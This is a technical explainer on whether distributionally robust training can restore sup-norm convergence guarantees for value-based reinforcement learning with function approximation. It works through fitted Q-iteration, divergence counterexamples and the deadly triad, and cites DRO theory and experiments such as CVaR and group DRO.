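# Can distributionally robust training guarantee uniform convergence in reinforcement learning with function approximation?

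## What is the question, and what would count as a yes?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions that collects as much reward as possible over time. After each action, the program receives a reward and arrives in a new situation. Value-based methods estimate the total reward still to come for every combination of situation and action. If these estimates fit in a table, the classical algorithms provably converge to the correct value in every cell. Problems with too many combinations for a table require a linear model or a neural network instead, and the proof no longer applies.

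Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a supervised model to minimise the loss under the worst distribution in a set, rather than the average loss on the data. It aims to keep the error small across the whole input space. Value learning with a neural network is largely repeated supervised learning, so it is natural to try DRO there. The question is whether this restores the guarantee that tabular learning has, that the values converge to the optimal ones at every state and action.

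### A machine that wears out

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states s, actions a, a reward r(s,a), and a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to each possible next state s′. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A discount factor γ multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. Rewards matter for roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, called the effective horizon, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

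In this example, a machine is either good or worn, and in each period its owner either runs it or repairs it. Nothing is random, and the discount factor γ is 1/2 to keep the arithmetic short.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 6 | worn | 8 |
| good | repair | 0 | good | 4 |
| worn | run | 1 | worn | 3 |
| worn | repair | 0 | good | 4 |

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its Q-function gives, for each pair (s,a), the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. At least one policy is best from every starting state at once (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). Its Q-function is Q*, shown in the last column of the table. Q* is all we need to find an optimal policy, because the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest Q* value in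 each state, is optimal. In our example, the greedy policy runs the machine when it is good (8, against 4 for repairing) and repairs it when it is worn (4, against 3 for running).

The Bellman operator T turns one set of estimates into another by looking a single step ahead:

(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

The expectation is over the next state s′. Q* is the only function that T leaves unchanged. For example, when the good machine runs, 8 = 6 + ½ · 4. Value iteration starts from any guess and applies T repeatedly. Starting from a table of zeros, the first application gives (6, 0, 1, 0), in the order of the rows above, and the second gives (6.5, 3, 1.5, 3). The largest error falls from 8 to 4 to 1.5. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and the convergence proof for tables relies on this contraction.

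### Value learning as a chain of regressions

Function approximation means choosing the estimate from a restricted class of functions, such as all linear combinations of some features or all settings of a network's weights. The central algorithm in the theory is fitted Q-iteration (FQI), which uses a dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′) whose pairs (s, a) come from a training distribution μ. Each round computes the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) for every transition, using the previous round's Q, and then fits a new function to those targets by least squares. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a round as a Bellman step followed by a projection onto the class, weighted by μ. DQN, the network-based method that learned to play video games from pixels, is close to FQI. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*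 (Chen and Jiang, 2019) describes DQN as a stochastic version of FQI when it runs on previously collected data and updates its targets slowly.

Suppose the class for the machine has one adjustable number w and contains the functions w · (8, 4, 3, 4), including Q* at w = 1. Theorists call this property realizability, and in supervised learning it would be about the most one could ask of a function class. If FQI starts at w = 0, with equal weight on the four rows and no sampling noise, its first targets are (6, 0, 1, 0). No multiple of (8, 4, 3, 4) matches them, and the best fit is w ≈ 0.49. The next two rounds give 0.74 and 0.86, and w keeps rising towards 1.

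That good result is specific to this example. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe a construction by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which the fitted iteration diverges even with unlimited data, exact minimisation and a one-parameter linear class that contains the target function. This can happen because each round of FQI regresses onto TQ, where Q is the previous round's estimate, rather than onto Q*, and TQ may lie outside the class even when Q* is in it.

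Bellman completeness, which requires TQ to be in the class for every Q in the class, rules this out. Roughly speaking, as *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) explains, completeness keeps the approximation error from multiplying from one stage to the next. But it is an awkward condition to meet. A class with Q* as its only member is complete, since T maps Q* to itself. Adding the all-zero function makes the class incomplete, because T maps that function to (6, 0, 1, 0), which is not in the class. Although a richer class can only help realizability, it can break completeness, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a single extra function is enough to do so. A bigger network, the usual remedy for underfitting, is therefore not guaranteed to help here.

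### Where the error sits

Regression controls average error, which is naturally measured by the μ-weighted L2 norm, the square root of the mean squared error when (s,a) is drawn from the data distribution μ. The sup norm, or L-infinity norm, is the largest absolute error over all state-action pairs, however rarely they appear in the data.

Suppose μ puts 1% of its weight on running a worn machine and 33% on each of the other three rows, and an estimate is right everywhere except on the rare row, where it gives 5 instead of 3. Its μ-weighted L2 error is √(0.01 · 4) = 0.2, but its sup-norm error is 2. The estimate predicts the value of a typical row from the data rather well, but the greedy policy now runs the worn machine forever, because 5 is greater than 4, and gets a total of 2 instead of the 4 it would get by repairing it. The error also spreads from this pair, which has almost no data,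 to a pair with plenty. In the next round, the target for running a good machine becomes 6 + ½ · 5 = 8.5 instead of 8, an error of 0.5.

Both effects arise because taking the largest of several estimates favours those that are too high, and estimates are most likely to be badly off where data are scarce. Jiang and Xie give the same warning for a bandit, a decision problem with a single state and several actions ("arms") of unknown mean reward. The arm with the highest estimated mean may be a poor one that looked good in a handful of trials, even when a much better arm has abundant data. A small average error can therefore be of little use in value learning, which makes the sup norm the natural measure of error to ask about.

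We also need to distinguish the value error, which is the gap between Q and Q*, from the Bellman error, which is the gap between Q and TQ. Training can target the Bellman error because it involves only the estimate, the rewards and the next states, whereas the value error involves Q*, which the learner is trying to find. If either error is zero at every state-action pair, so is the other. Otherwise, their sizes can differ greatly. For example, if Q is Q* + 1 everywhere, the value error is 1, but TQ is Q* + γ, so the Bellman error is only 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99.

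*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows how Bellman error relates to value error in the simpler task of evaluating a fixed policy. The Bellman error at a state-action pair equals the value error at that pair minus γ times the expected value error at the next pair, so value errors of the same sign offset each other. At γ = 0.99, if the absolute Bellman error averages 1 over the pairs the policy visits, the absolute value error can average anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

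With incomplete data, the gap between Bellman error and value error can be arbitrarily large. In an example from Fujimoto and colleagues, every reward is zero, so every true value is zero. The dataset contains one transition, from a first state to a second, and none out of the second. If the first state is assigned the value C and the second C/γ, the Bellman error on the data is C − γ · C/γ = 0 for any C.

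### Two meanings of a phrase, and two similar names

In mathematical analysis, a sequence of functions converges uniformly when its largest deviation from the limit goes to zero. Here the functions are the learned values and the limit is Q*, so a yes requires the sup-norm value error to go to zero.

In statistical learning theory, uniform convergence has a different meaning, which is that an error bound holds for every function in a class at once. For one fixed classifier, the error rate on n random examples lies within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true error rate with probability at least 1 − δ. Extending this guarantee to every classifier in a finite class adds a term in the logarithm of the class's size. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Bai and Wang, 2020) proves results of this type for policies, showing that one dataset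 can be used to estimate the expected return of every policy in a class to within ε with high probability. The policy with the highest estimated return then falls short of the best in the class by at most 2ε, because its own return can be overestimated by at most ε and the best policy's underestimated by at most ε.

That guarantee is valuable, but its maximum is over policies or functions, and it controls only an average for each one. It therefore implies little about the error at each pair. In the worn machine example, unlimited data from μ would determine the mean squared error of every function in the class exactly, including the faulty estimate's 0.04, but the faulty estimate would still be wrong by 2 on the rare row. Proofs about value learning use the statistical sense to get from finite samples to population averages. Getting from those averages to every pair is a further step, and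 the one where DRO might help.

Two research fields also have confusingly similar names. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, 2025) defines distributionally robust reinforcement learning as seeking policies that remain effective when the environment differs from the one that produced the training data. Distributional reinforcement learning models the full distribution of possible returns instead of only their mean. Worst-case training of the regressions inside FQI differs from both because it changes only how the fit weighs its errors, leaving the environment and the target Q* unchanged.

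### Three grades of answer

Stated precisely, the question is this. Let a value-learning algorithm produce estimates Q₁, Q₂ and so on from a given function class and training distribution μ, and replace the average loss in one or more of its steps by the worst expected loss over a set of distributions. Under what conditions on the class, on μ and on the set do the estimates approach Q* in the sup norm? The evidence can support a yes of different strengths:

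1. **Convergence.** The sup-norm value error goes to zero as rounds and data increase. This is the guarantee that tables have.
2. **Bounded error.** The sup-norm value error ends up below some number B, which may depend on γ and on how well the class can represent the targets.
3. **A near-optimal policy.** The greedy policy earns almost as much as the best one, whatever the state of the values.

An error bound is useful only if it is small. If rewards lie between 0 and R, all true values lie between 0 and R/(1 − γ), so any algorithm that clips its estimates to that range has an error of at most R/(1 − γ). For the machine, the range is 0 to 12, so a theorem with B = 12 would guarantee no more than clipping does.

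"Near-optimal" also needs a definition. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, require the policy's value to be within ε of the optimal value from every state. Chen and Jiang require only a small average shortfall over the starting states, which is easier to satisfy and permits bad behaviour in states that a run seldom reaches.

Value estimates that are accurate everywhere are enough to produce a good policy. If every estimate is within B of the true value, the greedy action is worse than the best one by at most 2B at each step, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most 2B/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this limit is 200B, so even a B that seems small may not usefully guarantee the policy's performance.

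The reverse implication fails, because a greedy policy can be optimal even when the sup-norm error is not small. In the machine example, two rounds of value iteration from zero leave the estimates off by as much as 1.5, yet the greedy policy is already optimal. The sup norm also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, though they can affect the greedy policy differently. If the faulty estimate for running a worn machine had been 1 instead of 5, the sup-norm error would still be 2, but the owner would correctly choose to repair, and the wrong value would not affect the maximum in the Bellman targets.

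Chen and Jiang give the general version. FQI may oscillate forever without a fixed point, so its values need not converge. Under completeness, its greedy policy still comes within ε of optimal, relative to the range of values, given enough rounds and on the order of C · ln(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴) samples. Here |F| is the size of the function class, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and C is the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between the state-action density that any policy can produce and the density of μ.

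This C must cover all policies, including ones nobody would want to follow, which is arguably too much to demand. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the example of a two-armed bandit whose good arm dominates the data. Finding a good policy should be easy there, but C must also cover the policy that pulls the bad arm, so it grows without limit as data on that arm become scarcer. Jiang and Xie analyze a more cautious rule for bandits, which ranks arms by the lower end of a confidence interval. If the intervals are valid, the rule's loss is at most the best arm's true mean minus the lower end of that arm's interval, however uncertain the other arms are. A learner can therefore choose well while knowing little about most of its options, so a proof that an algorithm cannot get the values right everywhere does not settle whether its policy is good.

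## Why do convergence proofs for tables fail when values are approximated?

Tabular methods are guaranteed to converge because the Bellman operator T is a γ-contraction. Applying T to any two Q-functions shrinks the sup-norm distance between them to at most γ times its original value. Function approximation adds a regression after each application of T, and the regression can undo this shrinking.

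### Why a table converges

Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two Q-functions whose largest gap over all pairs is d.

1. In every next state s′, the maximum of Q₁ and the maximum of Q₂ differ by at most d. If b is the best action in s′ according to Q₁, then Q₂(s′,b) is at least Q₁(s′,b) − d, so the maximum of Q₂ is at least the maximum of Q₁ minus d. The same argument works with Q₁ and Q₂ exchanged.
2. T averages these maxima over the possible next states. Since every difference lies between −d and d, so does their average.
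3. The reward r(s,a) is the same in TQ₁ and TQ₂, so it cancels, and T multiplies what remains by γ. TQ₁ and TQ₂ therefore differ by at most γd at every pair.

Now let Q₂ be Q*. Since T leaves Q* unchanged, the sup-norm error after k rounds of value iteration is at most γᵏ times the initial error, which goes to zero. Chen and colleagues use this rate to show that ln(initial error/ε)/(1 − γ) rounds are enough to bring the error down to ε. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and a starting table of zeros, the initial error is at most 100, and about 921 rounds reduce it to 0.01. The formula does not contain the number of states, so a larger table requires more computation per round but not more rounds.

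Value iteration uses the transition probabilities, which a learner usually does not know. Q-learning works from observed transitions instead. After each transition (s, a, r, s′), it moves one cell of the table part of the way towards a target:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · (r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′))

Convergence to Q* requires the learner to update every state-action pair infinitely often. For each pair, the step sizes α must add up to infinity, while their squares must add up to a finite number. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, adopt these standard conditions for a table in which each cell holds one value for a whole group of states. The infinite sum lets an estimate move as far as needed from a bad starting guess. The finite sum of squares makes the later steps small enough to average out the randomness of the next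 state. A step of 1/n at the nth update of a pair meets both conditions, whereas a constant step of 0.1 fails the second and generally leaves the estimates fluctuating.

Q-learning can update a table's cells in almost any order because the contraction holds for each cell separately. The expected target for any cell differs from that cell's true value by at most γ times the largest current error in the table. How often a state-action pair appears in the data therefore affects how fast the table converges, but not the values it converges to. With function approximation, these frequencies can determine whether the values converge at all.

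### The fit uses a different norm

For a table, the projection step of fitted Q-iteration changes nothing, because a table can match every target at any state-action pair with positive weight. A smaller function class has to approximate the targets. Projection onto a linear class never increases distances in the μ-weighted L2 norm, but T is guaranteed to contract in the sup norm. Fu and colleagues point out that, because of this mismatch, applying T and then projecting need not be a contraction under any norm.

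The counterexample of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy has two states and no choice of actions. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. Let V(s) be the estimated value of state s. The function class has one weight w and sets V(1) = w and V(2) = 2w, so w = 0 gives the true values.

Both states lead to state 2, so T replaces (w, 2w) with (2γw, 2γw). The next table shows one round starting from w = 1, with γ = 0.99 and equal weight on the two states. The true values are zero, so the norm of the estimates is also their error.

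| Stage | Values of states 1 and 2 | Sup norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2 | 2 | 1.58 |
| After T | 1.98, 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| After the fit | 1.188, 2.376 | 2.376 | 1.88 |

Applying T slightly reduces the sup norm but increases the L2 norm. The fit then reduces the L2 norm but increases the sup norm, leaving both 18.8% larger than at the start of the round.

For a general γ, each round of fitting sets the new weight w′ to the value that minimises (w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)². Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w′ = 6γw, so each round multiplies w by 6γ/5. If γ is above 5/6, the values diverge from any starting weight except zero. At γ = 0.99, a weight that starts at 1 is about 5.6 after 10 rounds and about 30 million after 100.

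Changing the norm cannot fix the proof. Every function in the class is a multiple of (1, 2), so its length in any norm is proportional to |w| and grows by the same factor as |w|. The class is realizable, but it is not Bellman complete because T produces two equal values, and the only function of the form (w, 2w) with equal values is zero.

Divergence is the extreme case. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also describe an earlier example by Dimitri Bertsekas in which the weights converge, but to a poor estimate of the optimal values, even though the function class contains a good one.

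### The weights decide

Suppose the training distribution puts probability p on state 1 and 1 − p on state 2. The fit now minimises p(w′ − 2γw)² + (1 − p)(2w′ − 2γw)², and the same calculation gives

w′ = γ · (4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p) · w

| Weight p on state 1 | Factor per round | Diverges for γ above | Factor at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | γ | never | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.027γ | 0.974 | 1.017 |
| 0.5 | 1.2γ | 0.833 | 1.188 |
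| 0.9 | 1.692γ | 0.591 | 1.675 |
| 1 | 2γ | 0.5 | 1.98 |

When all the data come from state 1, each round of fitting sets w to 2γw. The regression error on the training data is zero in every round, but the values go to infinity. This happens because the function class fixes the value of state 2 at twice the value of state 1, so raising w also raises V(2), which determines the next target. Data from state 2 counteract this growth because the target there is γ times the state's own value. When all the data come from state 2, w is multiplied by γ each round and the values converge at both states, even though the data never cover state 1.

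At γ = 0.99, putting about 4% of the weight on state 1 is enough to cause divergence. Distributionally robust training changes these weights, and nothing in the example suggests that it would change them in a way that prevents divergence. It moves weight towards data with large errors, which may not be the data that stabilise training.

The damage depends on how the function class extends a fit from one state to another. Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, proved convergence for a wide class of methods, with approximators such as k-nearest-neighbour, by treating the approximators themselves as expansion or contraction mappings. *Limiting Extrapolation in Linear Approximate Value Iteration* explains that such "averagers" are safe because they interpolate between the values at fixed anchor points, and an interpolated value cannot be larger than the largest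 anchor value. The fit therefore never increases the sup norm, and the update remains a contraction. Linear regression can increase the sup norm, as the doubling in the two-state example shows.

### Baird's example and the deadly triad

*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives a counterexample in which training fails to converge even though the function class can represent every possible set of values. The standard version has seven states, zero rewards and γ = 0.99. The policy under evaluation always moves to state 7, but training gives all seven states equal weight. The estimated value is 2wᵢ + w₈ for each of the first six states and w₇ + 2w₈ for the seventh.

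With eight weights for seven states, this class is both realizable and complete, and an exact least-squares fit in each round would behave like a table. The weights diverge when the algorithm instead takes a small gradient step towards the targets, treating them as constants. Suppose all the weights start at 1 except w₇, which starts at 10. The first six states then have an estimated value of 3 and the seventh has 12, so every target is 0.99 · 12 = 11.88. The updates for the first six states raise the shared weight w₈, each with an error of 8.88, while the update for the seventh lowers it with an error of only 0.12. Because w₈ has a coefficient of 2 in the value of state 7, its rise increases all the targets for the next step. The weights grow without limit for any positive step size, even if the algorithm computes every update exactly.

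Even with Bellman completeness, therefore, an algorithm that moves only part of the way to its targets can diverge. Neural networks learn by gradient steps, so both this problem and the one in the two-state example are relevant to them.

Textbooks attribute such failures to a combination of three ingredients known as the deadly triad:

- **Function approximation:** a restricted class links the values of different states.
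- **Bootstrapping:** the targets contain the learner's own current estimates.
- **Off-policy data:** the training distribution differs from the one that the policy under evaluation would produce.

In the two-state example, removing function approximation, bootstrapping or off-policy data restores convergence. A table stores the two values separately, and both shrink to zero. Without bootstrapping, the targets are the actual discounted returns, which are all zero, so the first fit gives w = 0. With on-policy data, a run that starts in state 1 spends its first step there and the rest in state 2, which gives state 1 a discounted weight of 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 that weight is 1%, below the 4% at which divergence begins.

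Fitted Q-iteration has all three ingredients by design. It bootstraps, it uses a restricted function class, and its data usually come from policies other than the one it is learning. Updating all states equally often does not avoid the problem, because a uniform distribution over states is also off-policy for almost any policy.

Staying on-policy is also harder when searching for the best policy than when evaluating a fixed one. The greedy policy can change whenever the values change, so there is no single distribution to stay on, and some on-policy methods oscillate indefinitely. Fairbank and Alonso's *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation* gives specific examples of divergence under a greedy policy. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also note that their counterexample has versions with several actions, in which least-squares value iteration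 can produce poor policies even though the function class contains the optimal values.

These examples show what can happen, not how often it does. Fu and colleagues observed divergence in only 0.9% of their experiments. On a set of small problems where they could compute Q* exactly, they also compared the sup-norm error of fitted Q-iteration with that of a direct least-squares fit to Q* within the same function class. With small networks, fitted Q-iteration often ended up much further from Q* than the direct fit, so much of the error came from the chain of regressions rather than from the limits of the class. With large networks, approximation caused little trouble, presumably because a large network can fit nearly any target and so behaves almost like a table. That is encouraging, but such a close fit is much easier to achieve on a few hundred states than on a problem too large to enumerate.

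### What an accurate fit would guarantee

Suppose a fit had a sup-norm guarantee, so that in every round the new estimate is within ε of its target at every state. *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) gives the classical bound for this case, with a short proof for state values V.

The first part tracks the value error. T multiplies the current sup-norm error by at most γ, and the fit adds at most ε. Repeating this indefinitely gives a limit of at most

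ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

The values need not converge, but in the long run they stay within this distance of the optimal ones at every state.

The second part turns a value error of B into a policy loss. For Q-functions the limit was 2B/(1 − γ). For state values it is 2γB/(1 − γ), because a policy based on them looks one step ahead before it uses them, which discounts their errors once more. Substituting B = ε/(1 − γ) gives the full bound:

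policy loss in the limit ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the value error is at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 100, which most users would probably accept. The bound on the policy loss is 198, which guarantees nothing because no policy can lose more than 100. Lowering the bound to 1 would require an ε of about 0.00005 in every round.

For tables with one value per group of states, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove bounds of the same form as the one above, where ε is the largest difference between the optimal values of two states in the same group. They give an example that attains both the value bound and the policy bound exactly, so neither can be improved in general, though they add that real applications may rarely come close to the worst case. They also prove that the values converge with grouped states, and that the sup-norm error at the limit is at most ε/(1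 − γ), whatever the sampling weights within each group.

The two-state example does not contradict the classical bound. After one round with equal weights, the fit misses its target by 0.8γ|w| at state 1 and by 0.4γ|w| at state 2. These errors are proportional to |w|, so no fixed ε covers every round when w grows. The bound assumes that the fitting errors stay small, but the algorithm's own estimates determine the targets it fits.

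Munos points out that a small ε is also hard to ensure, because regression controls only an average error. With N equally weighted states, the largest error can be √N times the root-mean-square error. For a million states, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 allows an error of 10 at a single state.

Worst-case training is meant to close that gap, but a small ε also requires the class to contain a function close to every target that arises. In the two-state example, the targets are pairs of equal values, and the class contains no such pair except zero, regardless of how the fit weights its errors.

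## What does distributionally robust training guarantee in supervised learning?

In supervised learning, the targets stay fixed while the model trains, so we can examine what worst-case training achieves by itself before adding the moving targets of fitted Q-iteration.

### A game against reweighted data

Let ℓ(θ; z) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on a data point z = (x, y), which consists of an input and its target. Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average of this loss over the training distribution P. DRO instead solves

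minimise over θ: the maximum over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)]

where U is the ambiguity set. The formula describes a game in which the model picks θ, and an imaginary adversary then picks the distribution Q in U that makes the model's expected loss largest. Usually the adversary can only reweight the data. It gives each point a weight L(z) = Q(z)/P(z), which cannot be negative and must average 1 under P. The guarantee follows directly from the definition: if the worst-case loss is B, the expected loss is at most B under every distribution in U. How much this is worth depends on U.

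One way to define U is to limit how far the weights stray from 1. An f-divergence ball contains every Q for which E_P[f(L)] ≤ ρ, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0 and ρ is the radius. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2021) studies a family of these balls in which f(t) grows like tᵏ, with k > 1. The case k = 2 is the χ² ball, with f(t) = (t − 1)²/2. A smaller k penalizes large weights less, which enlarges the ball and strengthens the adversary.

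Conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps every weight at 1/α. The adversary maximizes the loss by putting the maximum weight on the worst α fraction of the data, so the objective is the mean loss over that fraction. This objective bounds the mean loss of every subpopulation that makes up at least α of the data, even if nobody knows which points belong to it. In the machine example, the faulty estimate is wrong only on a row with 1% of the weight, so its average squared error is 0.04, but its CVaR at α = 0.01 is 4.

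If the subpopulations are known, the adversary can choose among them directly. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides the training data into groups and lets U contain all mixtures of them. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest one. This method, group DRO, therefore minimises the loss of the worst group.

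Wasserstein balls limit how far probability mass moves through the data space, rather than how much the weights on the training points change. Unlike the other sets, they can therefore contain distributions that put mass on points absent from the data. Duchi and Namkoong note that this flexibility makes the optimisation tractable only in restrictive cases. The adversary must also choose a target for each new point, so the guarantee is informative at these points only if their true targets are close to those of nearby training points.

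### CVaR on ten points

CVaR has a second form, its dual, which replaces the adversary with a single number η:

CVaR_α = the minimum over η of { η + (1/α) · E_P[max(ℓ − η, 0)] }

For any η, the adversary's expected loss is η plus the weighted average of ℓ − η. Dropping the negative terms and raising every remaining weight to its cap of 1/α cannot decrease this, so the expression in braces is an upper bound. The bound is exact when η is the threshold that separates the worst α fraction of losses from the rest. Training can therefore minimise over θ and η together instead of solving a game.

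Suppose a model predicts the same constant c for ten equally weighted points, eight with target 0 and two with target 10. With squared loss, ordinary training gives the mean, c = 2, and the losses are 4 on the eight points and 64 on the two. The worst half consists of both points with loss 64 and three with loss 4, so its mean loss is 28. The dual gives the same value at η = 4, since 4 + 2 · (0.2 · 60) = 28.

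| Objective | Best c | Loss on the eight points | Loss on the two points | Average loss | Mean of worst half | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 4 | 64 | 16 | 28 | 64 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 20 | 24 | 36 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

At α = 0.5, the solution c = 4 is also the ordinary mean after doubling the weight of the two points with target 10. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss, the model family and the ambiguity set are all convex, and both sets are compact, the DRO solution minimises the average loss under some distribution in U. Choosing that distribution would require solving the DRO problem first. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, they give an example in which no fixed weighting produces the DRO solution.

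At α = 0.1, the cap on the weights is 10, so the adversary can put all the weight on a single point and the objective becomes the largest loss. With squared loss, minimising this objective also minimises the largest absolute error. The same holds for any n equally weighted points once α is at most 1/n. For a general P, the objective approaches the largest loss on the support of P as α goes to zero, ignoring events of probability zero. This links DRO to the sup norm, but the maximum covers only inputs that P can produce, and it measures the distance to the observed targets rather than to the function to be learned.

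Whether c = 5 is a good answer depends on where the ten targets came from. If they belong to ten different inputs and contain no noise, no constant has a smaller sup-norm error. If they are ten noisy observations at a single input, the regression function is their expected value, which we would estimate as 2, and the worst-case fit is off by 3 because the adversary reweighted the noise. Bellman targets can be noisy in the same way, because one action may lead to several next states, and a rare large reward skews the noise similarly.

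Some kinds of noise do not cause this problem. Duchi and Namkoong show that if a linear regression model is correct and its noise is symmetric with a single peak, the true parameters minimise the worst-case loss for every f-divergence ball.

### The price of a stronger adversary

For convex losses, Duchi and Namkoong's dual is convex for every f-divergence ball, so standard solvers can find the best parameters. Their main theorems show that with n samples and bounded losses, the trained model's worst-case loss exceeds the best achievable by an amount of order n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), up to logarithmic factors, where k* = k/(k − 1).

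| k | k* | Rate | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 3 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 1.25 | 5 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |

Duchi and Namkoong also prove matching lower bounds, so in the worst case no other method achieves a better exponent. The lower bounds use a loss that is nearly always zero but occasionally large. A strong adversary puts much more weight on this rare event, and a sample may contain too few instances of it to estimate its probability. For a fixed problem that satisfies smoothness conditions, they recover the usual n^(−1/2) rate.

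The radius of the ball matters as well as the exponent. For the χ² ball, their upper bound has a factor of 1 + 2ρ. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives the radius needed to cover every subpopulation of size α as ρ = (1/α − 1)²/2. The factor is therefore 2 for α = 50% and about 9,800 for α = 1%. The bound may be pessimistic, but it suggests that approaching the sup norm by shrinking α could require far more data.

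These theorems establish uniform convergence in the statistical sense, for the worst-case loss instead of the average. Duchi and Namkoong prove this by counting how many functions it takes to cover the class to within a given sup-norm distance. That number can be infinite even for simple classes, such as the classifiers that label an interval of the real line positive and everything else negative. Any two of these classifiers disagree somewhere, so their losses are one unit apart in the sup norm, and no finite collection covers them all.

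*Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) handles such cases using Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely functions in a class can match random signs on a sample. The paper's bound decreases as n^(−1/(2k*)). At k = 2 this is n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times the data, compared with 4 times at the usual n^(−1/2) rate. The paper derives the bound for linear classifiers, Gaussian kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer. These examples still use sup-norm covers to estimate the complexity, so only the general theorem applies more widely.

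In one of their experiments with a moderate adversary, Duchi and Namkoong replaced part of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits with typewritten ones, without marking which images were which in the training data. They then compared ordinary training with DRO over a χ² ball of radius 50. The table shows percentage errors on typewritten test digits, with ordinary training first and DRO second.

| Typewritten share of training data | All digits | Digit 9 | Digit 6 |
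|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35 / 16.78 | 30.12 / 25.98 | 35.63 / 38.39 |
| 1% | 6.01 / 5.18 | 10.73 / 5.81 | 7.97 / 7.97 |
| 10% | 2.10 / 0.61 | 3.44 / 0.59 | 1.77 / 0.39 |

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. When typewritten digits made up 10% of the training data, DRO cut the error on them by more than two thirds. It helped only slightly when the training data contained no typewritten digits, and the error on the digit 6 rose. Ordinary training with 1% typewritten images added lowered the overall error far more than DRO did without them.

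A second experiment tested DRO on recognising 120 breeds of dog. A prediction counted as correct if the right breed was among the top five guesses. By this measure, DRO raised accuracy on the hardest breed from 3% to 17%. Average accuracy also rose, from 28% to 38%, which is odd because DRO is supposed to trade average performance for performance on hard cases. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that DRO was also acting as a regulariser, and they caution against drawing firm conclusions from this experiment.

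### Networks that fit every training point

A large neural network can often reduce the loss on every training point to nearly zero. The average loss is then nearly zero however the points are reweighted, so a model that is nearly optimal for the ordinary average loss is also nearly optimal for DRO. Its errors on new data can still be concentrated in one group.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on three classification tasks. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise hair colour, and blond men are the rarest group. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

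| Task | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | strong weight penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

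With standard training, ERM and group DRO were both at least 99% accurate on every training group, and group DRO gained almost nothing over ERM on two of the three tasks and somewhat more on Waterbirds. The strong penalties, 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual size, prevented the networks from fitting all the training data. ERM then fit the common groups at the expense of the rare ones, while group DRO remained accurate on the rare groups. Regularisation alone made ERM worse on both image tasks. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help, and only early stopping worked.

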